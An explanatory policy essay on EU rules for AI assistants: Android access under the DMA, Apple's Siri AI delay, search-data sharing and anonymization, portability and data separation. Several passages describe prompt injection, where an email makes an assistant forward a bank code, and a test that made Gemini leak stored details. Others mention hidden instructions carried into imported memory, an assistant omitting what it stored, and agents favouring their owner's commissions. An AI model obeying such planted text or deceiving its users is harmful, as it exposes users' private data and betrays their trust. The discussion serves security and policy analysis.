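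An attacker might send an email that looks like an airline receipt but also tells the assistant to forward the latest code from the user's bank. An assistant that can only summarize mail would at worst produce a strange summary, but one that can also read text messages and send replies could find the code and pass it on. The risk comes from combining private data, text from strangers and the ability to act, and the same combination makes the assistant useful.

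Assistants can also take unauthorized actions without an attacker. In the kitchen, the assistant might misinterpret "her" and message the wrong person, or book the taxi for the wrong day. A phrase on the radio might activate it. Requiring confirmation before it sends or pays for anything would prevent many of these mistakes, but people who are asked to confirm every small step soon stop reading the requests.

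The five restricted features match this risk fairly well, since they let an assistant search across apps or act in them. Ambient data is a surprising omission because it includes input from the microphone and camera. The Commission may have thought the user's consent was enough, as ordinary Android apps can already ask for access to both. In its response to the draft, Apple (2026) raised the risks of accidental recording, data access and actions in apps. Apple knows the subject well but has an interest in the outcome, since the Commission could order similar access to the iPhone.

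The best reply to Google is that Gemini has the same weakness, because it reads the same messages and acts in the same apps. In a test, Jarin and colleagues used deliberately crafted content to get Gemini to leak stored details into emails. Google can answer that it knows how Gemini works and can fix it quickly, but can't inspect the servers behind a rival's assistant.

Google can also argue that more assistants give attackers more targets. Suppose each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. If ten are on the market, the chance that at least one is breached is about 18%. But a person who uses only one still faces a 2% risk. The average user is worse off only if the newcomers are less secure than Gemini, or if people give several assistants access to the same phone.

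Tests could show whether rival assistants are less secure than Gemini. A laboratory could try the same set of hidden instructions on every assistant, count how many succeed, and check whether each assistant asks before it spends money. If Gemini had to pass too, Google would have no reason to set a standard its own product couldn't meet, and users would learn about the security of the assistant most of them already have. The weakest part of the Commission's decision is that it requires Google's conditions to be non-discriminatory but describes certification only for other companies' apps. Scott Morton goes too far in arguing that the privacy objection fails because users ask assistants to read their mail, since a user who agrees to that hasn't agreed to let instructions in a stranger's email control the assistant.

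Google has appealed both of the Commission's July 16 decisions, this one and another on sharing search data, to the EU's General Court in Luxembourg (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*).

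Google also asked the court for urgent interim measures, but its spokesperson justified them only by the harm from sharing search data, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). That is slightly inconsistent with the warning of a catastrophe on Android, but the dates may explain it, since data sharing starts in January 2027 and the Android changes aren't due until August. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google has to keep preparing for the Android deadlines while the court considers the case.

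### Siri AI stays off European iPhones

Unlike Google, Apple held its product back. On June 8, 2026, it introduced Siri AI, the new version of its assistant based on Google's Gemini models, and announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Users there can get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the Commission hasn't designated under the DMA.

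In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blames regulators for rejecting every proposal it made for supporting other assistants safely. One proposal combined a "Trusted System Agent" with an 18-month rollout, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026). Apple says the Commission wanted it to give any assistant direct access to personal data without essential protections.

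The Commission disputes this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Associated Press). He described the 18-month plan as a request for an exemption, during which no other agent would have had an equal chance on the iPhone. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* also quotes him as saying Apple was "simply unable" to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards.

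Both accounts can be largely true. The DMA doesn't ban Siri AI, but once Siri can read a user's screen and act in apps, Apple has to offer rivals the same features. Scott Morton explains that this duty depends on what Siri can reach on the iPhone, so using Google's model doesn't change it.

Apple has a fair complaint about timing. Google got more than a year to open most features and two years for simultaneous hotwords, and Gemini stays on Android phones in the meantime. Apple asked for 18 months and the Commission refused. Google, which launched its assistant first, thus keeps its head start, an odd result for a law meant to help newcomers. The Commission still had a good reason to refuse, because people who tried Siri AI first might have stayed with it, as some people stayed with Bing after trying it. Giving Google an earlier deadline would have been more consistent.

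Talks haven't resolved the dispute. Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). According to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026), the Commission published a Q&A page in August that again contradicted Apple's explanation. For now, European iPhone owners have neither Apple's new assistant nor rival assistants with full access to their phones, which is the rule's clearest drawback so far. Scott Morton expects Apple to give way if Android phones start to offer a wider choice of assistants and draw customers away from Apple.

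Scott Morton also wants the Commission to investigate Apple's agreement with Google. If Gemini models power both Siri and Android's own assistant, Google has a place on nearly every European phone. Apple pays Google for the models, but Google pays Apple far more for search and could hide a payment for Gemini's position by raising that sum. The published terms don't show whether it has done so, which is a reasonable argument for an inquiry but not evidence of an infringement.

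### Why an open protocol isn't enough

Companies can also open their services voluntarily by agreeing on a common format, as many have with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Connecting each of ten agents separately to each of 100 services would require 1,000 connections. With a common format, each company adapts its own product once, for a total of 110 adaptations.

But a common format doesn't oblige anyone to grant access. The taxi company in the kitchen example could accept orders only from Gemini, or from no agent at all. Google decides which software may use the chip that detects hotwords, whatever protocol that software supports. A company can also withdraw access, as Meta did with WhatsApp's business interface.

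| | The EU's Android decision | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Google | Nobody |
| What it opens | 11 features of Android | Whatever functions a service chooses to offer |
| When the owner may refuse an agent | When the agent fails a legitimate safety condition | At any time |
| Where it applies | The EU | Anywhere |
| When rivals benefit | From 2027 | Already |

Voluntary protocols have advantages. Developers can improve them within weeks, while the Commission needed six months to specify Android's features and gave Google another year to open them. Protocols also suit restaurants, shops and taxi companies, most of which control no chokepoint and may lose a sale if they refuse an agent.

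An operating system's owner loses much less by refusing access, since few people will replace a phone to get a better assistant. Google may even gain if users settle for Gemini. Voluntary openness is least reliable where the owner competes with the companies that need access, and there a legal duty can compel access in a way a protocol can't. But under the Commission's decision, developers of outside apps still choose which tasks to publish and which stored data to share, so rival assistants will depend on voluntary cooperation even after Google has complied.

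## Rules on sharing, moving and separating data

Even with equal access to a phone, a rival assistant would lack the data that Google has collected from years of searches, calendars and conversations. Regulators can address this with three kinds of rules. Data-sharing rules require a company to give rivals data it has collected. Data portability rules let users take their own data to another provider in usable form. Data separation rules stop a company from combining data from different services, or using one service's data in another, at least without consent.

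Suppose Nora, who lives in Cork, uses Google's search engine, calendar and Gemini assistant. An entry in her calendar reads only "Munich, Tuesday 10:00". She recently searched for "notice period ireland after six years" and "rent munich one bedroom". Each record alone reveals little, but together they suggest that she is about to leave her job and the country.

| Remedy | Nora's searches | Nora's calendar | Main effect |
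|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Rivals get some of them, without her name and mixed with other people's | Stays with Google | Rivals learn what people look for |
| Portability | She takes a copy to another assistant | She takes a copy | She can leave without starting again |
| Separation | Google needs her consent to combine them with the calendar | The same | Google knows less about her as a whole |

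Sharing Google's search data with rivals wouldn't help Nora move to Claude, because nobody is supposed to be able to tell which searches are hers. If she copied her data to Claude, Google would still have the original unless she deleted it. Keeping her searches and calendar apart at Google wouldn't improve rivals' search engines.

### What Google has to share

Google has offered European rivals a search dataset since March 2024, but the dataset left out most of what they wanted. Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This rule removed more than 99% of distinct searches and 42% of total search volume, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Anonymizing Search* (2026). PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* reports that a full set for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9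 million. Only one company took out a license, and only for a small sample.

The European Commission rewrote those terms on July 16, 2026. Judge Mehta's December 2025 final judgment in the search case, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, imposes a narrower duty. The table compares that judgment with the Commission's decision, as described by the Commission and by PPC Land's report on the full text.

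| | US judgment | EU decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Facts about the pages in Google's index, and the user data behind two of its systems, GLUE and RankEmbed | Searches, the results shown, their positions, clicks and time spent |
| Ads | No advertising data | Where ads appeared and how users reacted, without the advertisers' web addresses |
| Recipients | Competitors that pass security checks and plan to compete, recertified yearly | Search engines, and chatbots that search the web, with at least 50,000 monthly EU users and either two years in business or €50 million in investment |
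| Anonymization | The plaintiffs decide, with a technical committee | The decision sets out each step |
| Price | Marginal cost | Cost of sharing plus a capped return |
| Permitted uses | Serving users through a search engine, search ads or an AI product | Improving search, but not advertising or training general-purpose AI models |
| Frequency | At least twice in six years | Daily batches, at least seven days old |
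| Start | No date yet | January 2027 |

A rival could learn from the American index data which web pages Google has found, when Google last visited them and how it scores them for spam. This would help the rival decide which pages to collect, but to decide which to show first, it needs to know what people do with the results. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Desfontaines describes typing "grand prix", clicking on nothing, then typing "grand prix attack" and ending up watching a chess video. A search engine learns from many such sequences that some people who type "grand prix" want a chess opening. GLUE and RankEmbed also draw on users' behavior, so the American data should help with ranking too, but two deliveries in six years would soon be out of date.

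The two authorities also treat AI differently. The EU data includes Google's AI Overviews and the first question in each AI Mode session, while the Commission left Gemini's data for later talks. The US judgment excludes user data that Google uses to train AI models for search, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Europe's Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era*. But the judgment's wording on permitted uses is looser. In Europe, OpenAI could use the data to help ChatGPT find the right web page, but not to train the language model that writes the answer. The US judgment lets a company use the data to serve people through an AI product, though how far that goes will depend on the license that the plaintiffs and the technical committee draw up.

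Europe's new price for Google's data is fairer than the old one but could still burden small companies. Google may charge for preparing, storing and sending the data, and recipients split the common costs equally. If those costs were €10 million a year and there were five recipients, each would pay €2 million. That would be €40 per user for a search engine with 50,000 users, but about one cent per user for ChatGPT, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Google may add a margin for very large recipients, but this doesn't lower the price for small ones.

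Google has appealed both orders. In May, Mehta refused to pause the American data sharing because the harm it might do was not yet known, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. MLex (2026) reports that the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets data, so that Google can ask again for a pause. In Europe, Google was due to send license agreements from September and samples in November, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe*.

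### Could a recipient find out who searched?

Google's objection, as Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes it, is that it must hand over "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". The phrase "search history" is misleading, because the first step in the Commission's method is to break up each person's history. The method would treat Nora's search about notice periods like this:

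1. Google removes her name, account, IP address and the time of day, and puts the records in random order.
2. It splits the search into words, names, addresses and similar items. If any of them appeared in the searches of 50 or fewer signed-in European users over 13 months, it drops the whole record.
3. It drops unusually long searches. In English, the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters, and Nora's search has 37.
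4. It replaces her location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people. If fewer than 1,000 signed-in users there searched that day in the same language on the same type of device, it gives only the country. If there are still too few, it drops the record.
5. It links up to three searches if one grew out of another, such as "rent munich" and "rent munich one bedroom".

Google's old method would have discarded a search that only four people had ever typed. The new one keeps it if each of its words is common. PPC Land reports that the new method removes between 10% and 20% of distinct searches, compared with at least 90% under the old one. Google points out that common words can still identify someone in combination. A village, an occupation and an illness may each be common but together fit only one person.

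Google said its engineers had identified several people in under two hours, using a week of Irish searches. The Commission replied that the testing took at least two months, involved 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts, and produced hand-picked examples. Google ran its test on the April draft, which set the minimum group at 50 users, compared with 1,000 in the final method, and included more precise locations. According to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, some of Google's findings went beyond what the Commission's advisers considered acceptable and led to changes. The test was therefore a fair criticism of the draft, but it doesn't show how well the final method works.

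The greater danger is that someone could link Nora's searches to each other. When AOL released search logs in 2006, it gave each user a number, so outsiders could group one woman's searches about her health, surname and neighborhood and identify her. The Commission's experts tried to link searches without such a number. In groups of 1,000 searches, they correctly linked those on similar topics as little as 10% of the time, and did hardly better than chance with unrelated ones. Nora's searches about notice periods and rents in Munich would be hard to link. The experts' report wrongly gave a success rate of 20% for very similar searches in groups of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50%. But linking two nearly identical searches reveals little more than either does alone.

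The Commission accepts a small remaining risk that people will be identified and relies on contracts to contain it. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment, delete it after 13 months and pass regular audits, and they may not try to identify anyone. Desfontaines, whom the Commission paid to help design the method, argues that a company wouldn't risk losing access to such valuable data. That is plausible for management but less so for a curious employee. Even a low rate of identification can affect many people. If a dataset held 30 billion records, identifying one in 100 million would expose 300 searches.

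Google also argues that contracts can't make up for incomplete anonymization, because EU privacy law requires data to be anonymous before it leaves Google. The Commission relies on guidelines it is drafting with Europe's data protection authorities, which allow technical and contractual protections to be combined. The EU's General Court may have to settle the dispute, and it could find that the method doesn't meet the legal standard even if it is technically sound.

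Independent critics also objected to the draft. Olejnik, a privacy researcher, warned that weak anonymization on this scale could enable lasting surveillance of people and places. In TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*, a representative of Brave said the data was not "provably anonymous". Brave's objection carries more weight because it has its own search engine and could have asked for the data, though it also sells search results that cheap Google data might undercut. The number of critical responses is less informative because, according to the Commission, Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the consultation and paid several respondents for taking part.

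### Would the data make rivals much better?

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing under Article 6(11)* (2026) argues that the Commission assumed an improvement without requiring evidence of one. Allcott and colleagues' estimate of a very small gain for Bing supports that argument.

Desfontaines replies that averages hide the problem. Any search engine can answer "capital of switzerland", but 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new, and users may abandon a search engine that fails on one search in ten. The Commission's method should help because it keeps new combinations of familiar words, but it removes rare names and misspellings, so rivals will still lack data for some of the searches they find hardest.

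Small search engines have the most to gain because they start with little data, but a start-up with fewer than 50,000 users can't apply. The Commission suggests that larger recipients could sell these start-ups better search results. PPC Land reports a prediction that Bing and DuckDuckGo will benefit before European companies such as Ecosia and Qwant, which haven't yet built the systems to use the data. That outcome would still weaken Google's position, but it would disappoint anyone who expects the rule to produce leading European search engines.

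Chatbots may gain more than Bing did in the estimate, because a language model needs a good search system to find current facts. An unnamed company told the Commission that it was building a search engine to handle about 80% of its traffic from its own index. In the United States, rivals can also show Google's results for up to 40% of their searches in the first year, with the limit falling over five years. This gives a newcomer usable results while it learns from the data.

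The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites AT&T, which had to license its patents for free under a 1956 settlement. Later research found that this raised innovation based on those patents by 12%. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because companies could use AT&T's transistor patents to make radios or computers, while recipients of Google's data may use it only to improve search.

### Taking an assistant's memory elsewhere

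Nora's calendar is the easiest thing to move. Google can export it in a standard format that other calendars read, and it also lets her download her searches. An assistant's memory has no common format. ChatGPT can export a user's conversations as a large archive, which another assistant has to interpret. Claude's import tool is simpler. The user asks the old assistant to write down what it remembers and pastes the answer into Claude.

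That works for plain facts, such as Nora's job title or a nut allergy, but she would still have to reconnect her accounts and rebuild her routines. Jarin and colleagues' audit suggests that the old assistant may also leave out some of what it has stored. A preference can also lose its context, since "prefers early flights" may be true only when Nora's employer is paying.

Importing an assistant's memory can also cause problems. If the old assistant saved a hidden instruction from a malicious email, the new one might follow it. Nora's records contain facts about friends and colleagues who never agreed to have them moved.

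EU law gives Nora the weakest rights over the data that is hardest to replace. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people obtain the data they have provided to one company and pass it to another. Regulators interpret this to include records of activity, such as searches, but not the company's own inferences. If Gemini has inferred that Nora is about to resign, she can ask to see that inference under a separate right of access, but Google needn't supply it in a form another assistant can use. A company normally has a month to respond, which is too slow for someone who wants to use two assistants side by side.

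Article 6(9) of the DMA goes further by requiring gatekeepers to provide free, continuous and real-time access to data that users supply or generate. Users can also authorize another company to collect it. But the duty covers only designated services, which include Google Search but not Google Calendar or Gemini, so Nora has a stronger right to move her searches than her appointments or her assistant's memory. Extending the duty to large agents would help, especially if it also covered saved instructions and inferences. Companies would object, though, that some inferences reveal how their systems work.

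The US has no general federal right of this kind. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) argues that people should have a right to reach their data and the services they depend on through an agent of their choice. Boulos works for Imbue, which makes agent tools and would benefit from such a right. The ACCESS Act, a bill he describes, is narrower. It would require large platforms to build interfaces through which an outside agent could examine a user's data and perhaps remove it. Its sponsors first drafted it after Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without authorization. That case also illustrates a risk of portability, because an interface that lets a trusted agent collect all of a user's data will let a fraudulent agent do the same if the user approves it by mistake.

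### Keeping data apart: Facebook and Article 5(2)

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, made the first major attempt to separate data through competition law. In February 2019 it ordered Facebook to stop combining its users' data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites unless those users freely agreed. Many outside websites contained a "Like" button or invisible Facebook code that reported visits even if nobody clicked. People had to accept this collection and combining of data to use Facebook. The authority considered Facebook dominant in social networks in Germany, and reasoned that a user with no real alternative couldn't give meaningful consent.

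Facebook, now Meta, argued that a competition authority had no right to enforce privacy law. A German appeals court suspended the order and later asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. In July 2023 that court ruled that a competition authority may consider breaches of the GDPR when deciding whether a company has abused a dominant position, provided it cooperates with privacy regulators.

The ruling also limited how Meta could justify the collection. Meta could call data necessary for its contract with users only if the data was indispensable to the service, not just because personalized posts or ads were useful. Meta's dominance didn't automatically make consent invalid, but users had to be able to refuse the extra processing and still get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta made it easier for users to keep their accounts separate, then ended its challenge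 in 2024, more than five years after the order.

Article 5(2) of the DMA makes the idea a standing duty. Without specific consent, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services or from outside companies. It also needs specific consent to use such data in a separate service, or to sign people in to other services to combine their data. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year.

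Meta responded in November 2023 by offering Europeans a choice between a paid subscription without ads and a free service with fully personalized ads. The Commission objected that people who didn't want to pay couldn't refuse to have their data combined. It fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for the period before November 2024, when Meta introduced a free version with less personalized ads. Meta appealed. The fine was roughly what Meta earned in half a day in 2024, so the Commission's order to change the choice matters more than the money. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer users a clearer choice from January 2026.

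### Consent when an agent needs everything

Meta could run a social network without tracking people across the web, but an agent often can't do its job without combining data. If Nora asks Gemini to find a flight that gets her to Munich on time, Gemini needs her calendar, her mail and perhaps her earlier flight searches.

Under the GDPR, OpenAI could argue that using Nora's calendar was indispensable to a task she had requested. A gatekeeper covered by Article 5(2) of the DMA can't use that argument and must get consent. Google therefore needs consent to combine Nora's searches with her calendar, because Search is a designated service. Gmail, Calendar and Gemini are not designated, so combining data from only those three falls outside the article. In 2023 the Bundeskartellamt obtained commitments from Google that give German users more control over data from some services the DMA doesn't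 cover, including Gmail.

Asking Nora to approve every combination would be impractical, since an agent connected to six services has 15 possible pairs and one connected to ten has 45. A single "allow everything" button is easier but hardly specific, because she can't know in June what the agent will combine in December. A better arrangement would treat her request as permission to use the data for that task, show her which sources the agent used, and ask separately before keeping any data or using it for another purpose.

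This amounts to a ban on secondary use. Gemini could combine her calendar and searches to book the flight, but Google couldn't use the result to choose ads or train models unless she agreed. Under a stricter ban on all combination, Gemini could show her Tuesday's appointment or her old searches, but it couldn't compare them to find that a flight she had looked up would arrive too late.

A ban on combining data is easier to enforce than a ban on secondary use, because an inspector can check whether two databases are connected. Under a ban on secondary use, the data can be combined, so the inspector has to trace how it is used afterwards. The combined data also remains exposed to hackers, employees and court orders. But a ban on secondary use suits agents better, because a ban on combination would remove much of their value, and people would probably click through any consent screen that allowed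 combination again. The audits and access logs that the Commission demands from recipients of search data could make a ban on secondary use enforceable if the Commission also required them from agent providers.

### Where sharing and separation conflict

A rival learns more from Nora's searches if it receives them in order, with the exact time and place, but those details also make her easier to identify. The Commission's limit of three linked searches is a compromise that lets rivals see how people reword a search, but not how an interest in notice periods leads to one in Munich rents.

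Sharing also gives more parties access to the data, so the Commission bars recipients from joining Google's records to their own logs. This protects users but makes the data less valuable to recipients than to Google, which can connect a search with the same person's other activity. Google would have a stronger privacy argument if it accepted similar limits on itself.

Portability can undo separation. If Nora moves her calendar, searches and Gemini memories to ChatGPT, OpenAI will hold the combined record that Article 5(2) was meant to keep from Google. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which doesn't contain this rule. Nora chose OpenAI, so she may be happy for it to hold the record. But to protect people who don't read the terms, regulators would have to apply a ban on secondary use to the receiving company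 as well, whatever its size.

### Loyalty, neutrality and ownership

Some critics think rules about data don't address the main problem, which is that the agent works for the company that runs it. The Open Markets Institute proposes applying fiduciary duties to agents that do the work of human agents. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, must put the client's interests first. Suppose one flight to Munich costs €180 and pays the agent's provider a €9 commission, while an equally good one costs €172 and pays nothing. An agent bound by this duty would recommend the cheaper flight. It also couldn't use what it knew about Nora's interview to sell her a more expensive ticket.

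A duty of loyalty to users would cover harms missing from any list of banned practices, but it would be hard to enforce because few users would notice what a disloyal agent left out. Courts would also have to decide what loyalty requires when a user's employer pays for the agent, or when the user asks for something that is bad for her. Human fiduciaries can often act despite a conflict of interest if the client agrees, so providers might add a consent clause to their terms. The duty would work best with a few firm rules, such as a ban on undisclosed commissions, and with audits that compare thousands of recommendations.

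Neutrality rules would protect the companies that build agents. *AI Neutrality* proposes barring model suppliers from discriminating unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similar customers, including their own products. Its main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent ran on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up. Anthropic's executives said they didn't want to help their chief competitor, but Anthropic also sold its own coding agent.

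The case shows how much damage a supplier can do to a start-up, and why the rule is hard to write. Refusing to supply a company that a rival is about to own may be reasonable, and a supplier short of computing power has to turn someone away. Competition offers some protection, since Windsurf could look for another model, but according to the report, even a temporary leader can do lasting harm if its model is much better for six months. That is possible, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had substantial shares of spending on such models in 2025, which weakens the case for a rule covering every supplier. A neutrality rule also wouldn't limit what a supplier learned from the data passing through its model.

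Separate ownership would remove the conflict of interest. In 1906 the US Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railroad could favor its own coal over a competitor's. A similar rule could stop the owner of a phone operating system or a search engine from owning an agent. Gemini's new owner would then have to ask Nora for access to her Google calendar, as OpenAI does.

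Separation would also do the most harm of any remedy if it were a mistake. Gemini depends on Google's chips, data centers and search index, so an independent Gemini might have to charge more or carry more ads. Its new owner could still ask Nora to connect every account. US courts have demanded strong proof before breaking up a company, and Mehta refused to order even the sale of Chrome. A legislature could go further, but separation would be hard to justify while ChatGPT remains larger than Gemini.

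Kapoor and colleagues instead propose "agent advocates", privately run agents that answer only to their users. These agents could browse a platform and bring back what the user wanted without exposing them to the platform's tracking, and negotiate directly with a seller's agent. Nora's advocate could then combine her calendar and searches without any company seeing the result.

The obstacles to a loyal agent are money, security and access. EY estimates that a complex task costs $1.20, so one a day would cost about $36 a month. An agent without ads or commissions would have to charge users for this or find a subsidy. Kapoor and colleagues therefore call for public access to computing power and independent models. Users would have to do much of the security work themselves, as with OpenClaw. Amazon could also block a loyal agent as easily as it blocked Muse.
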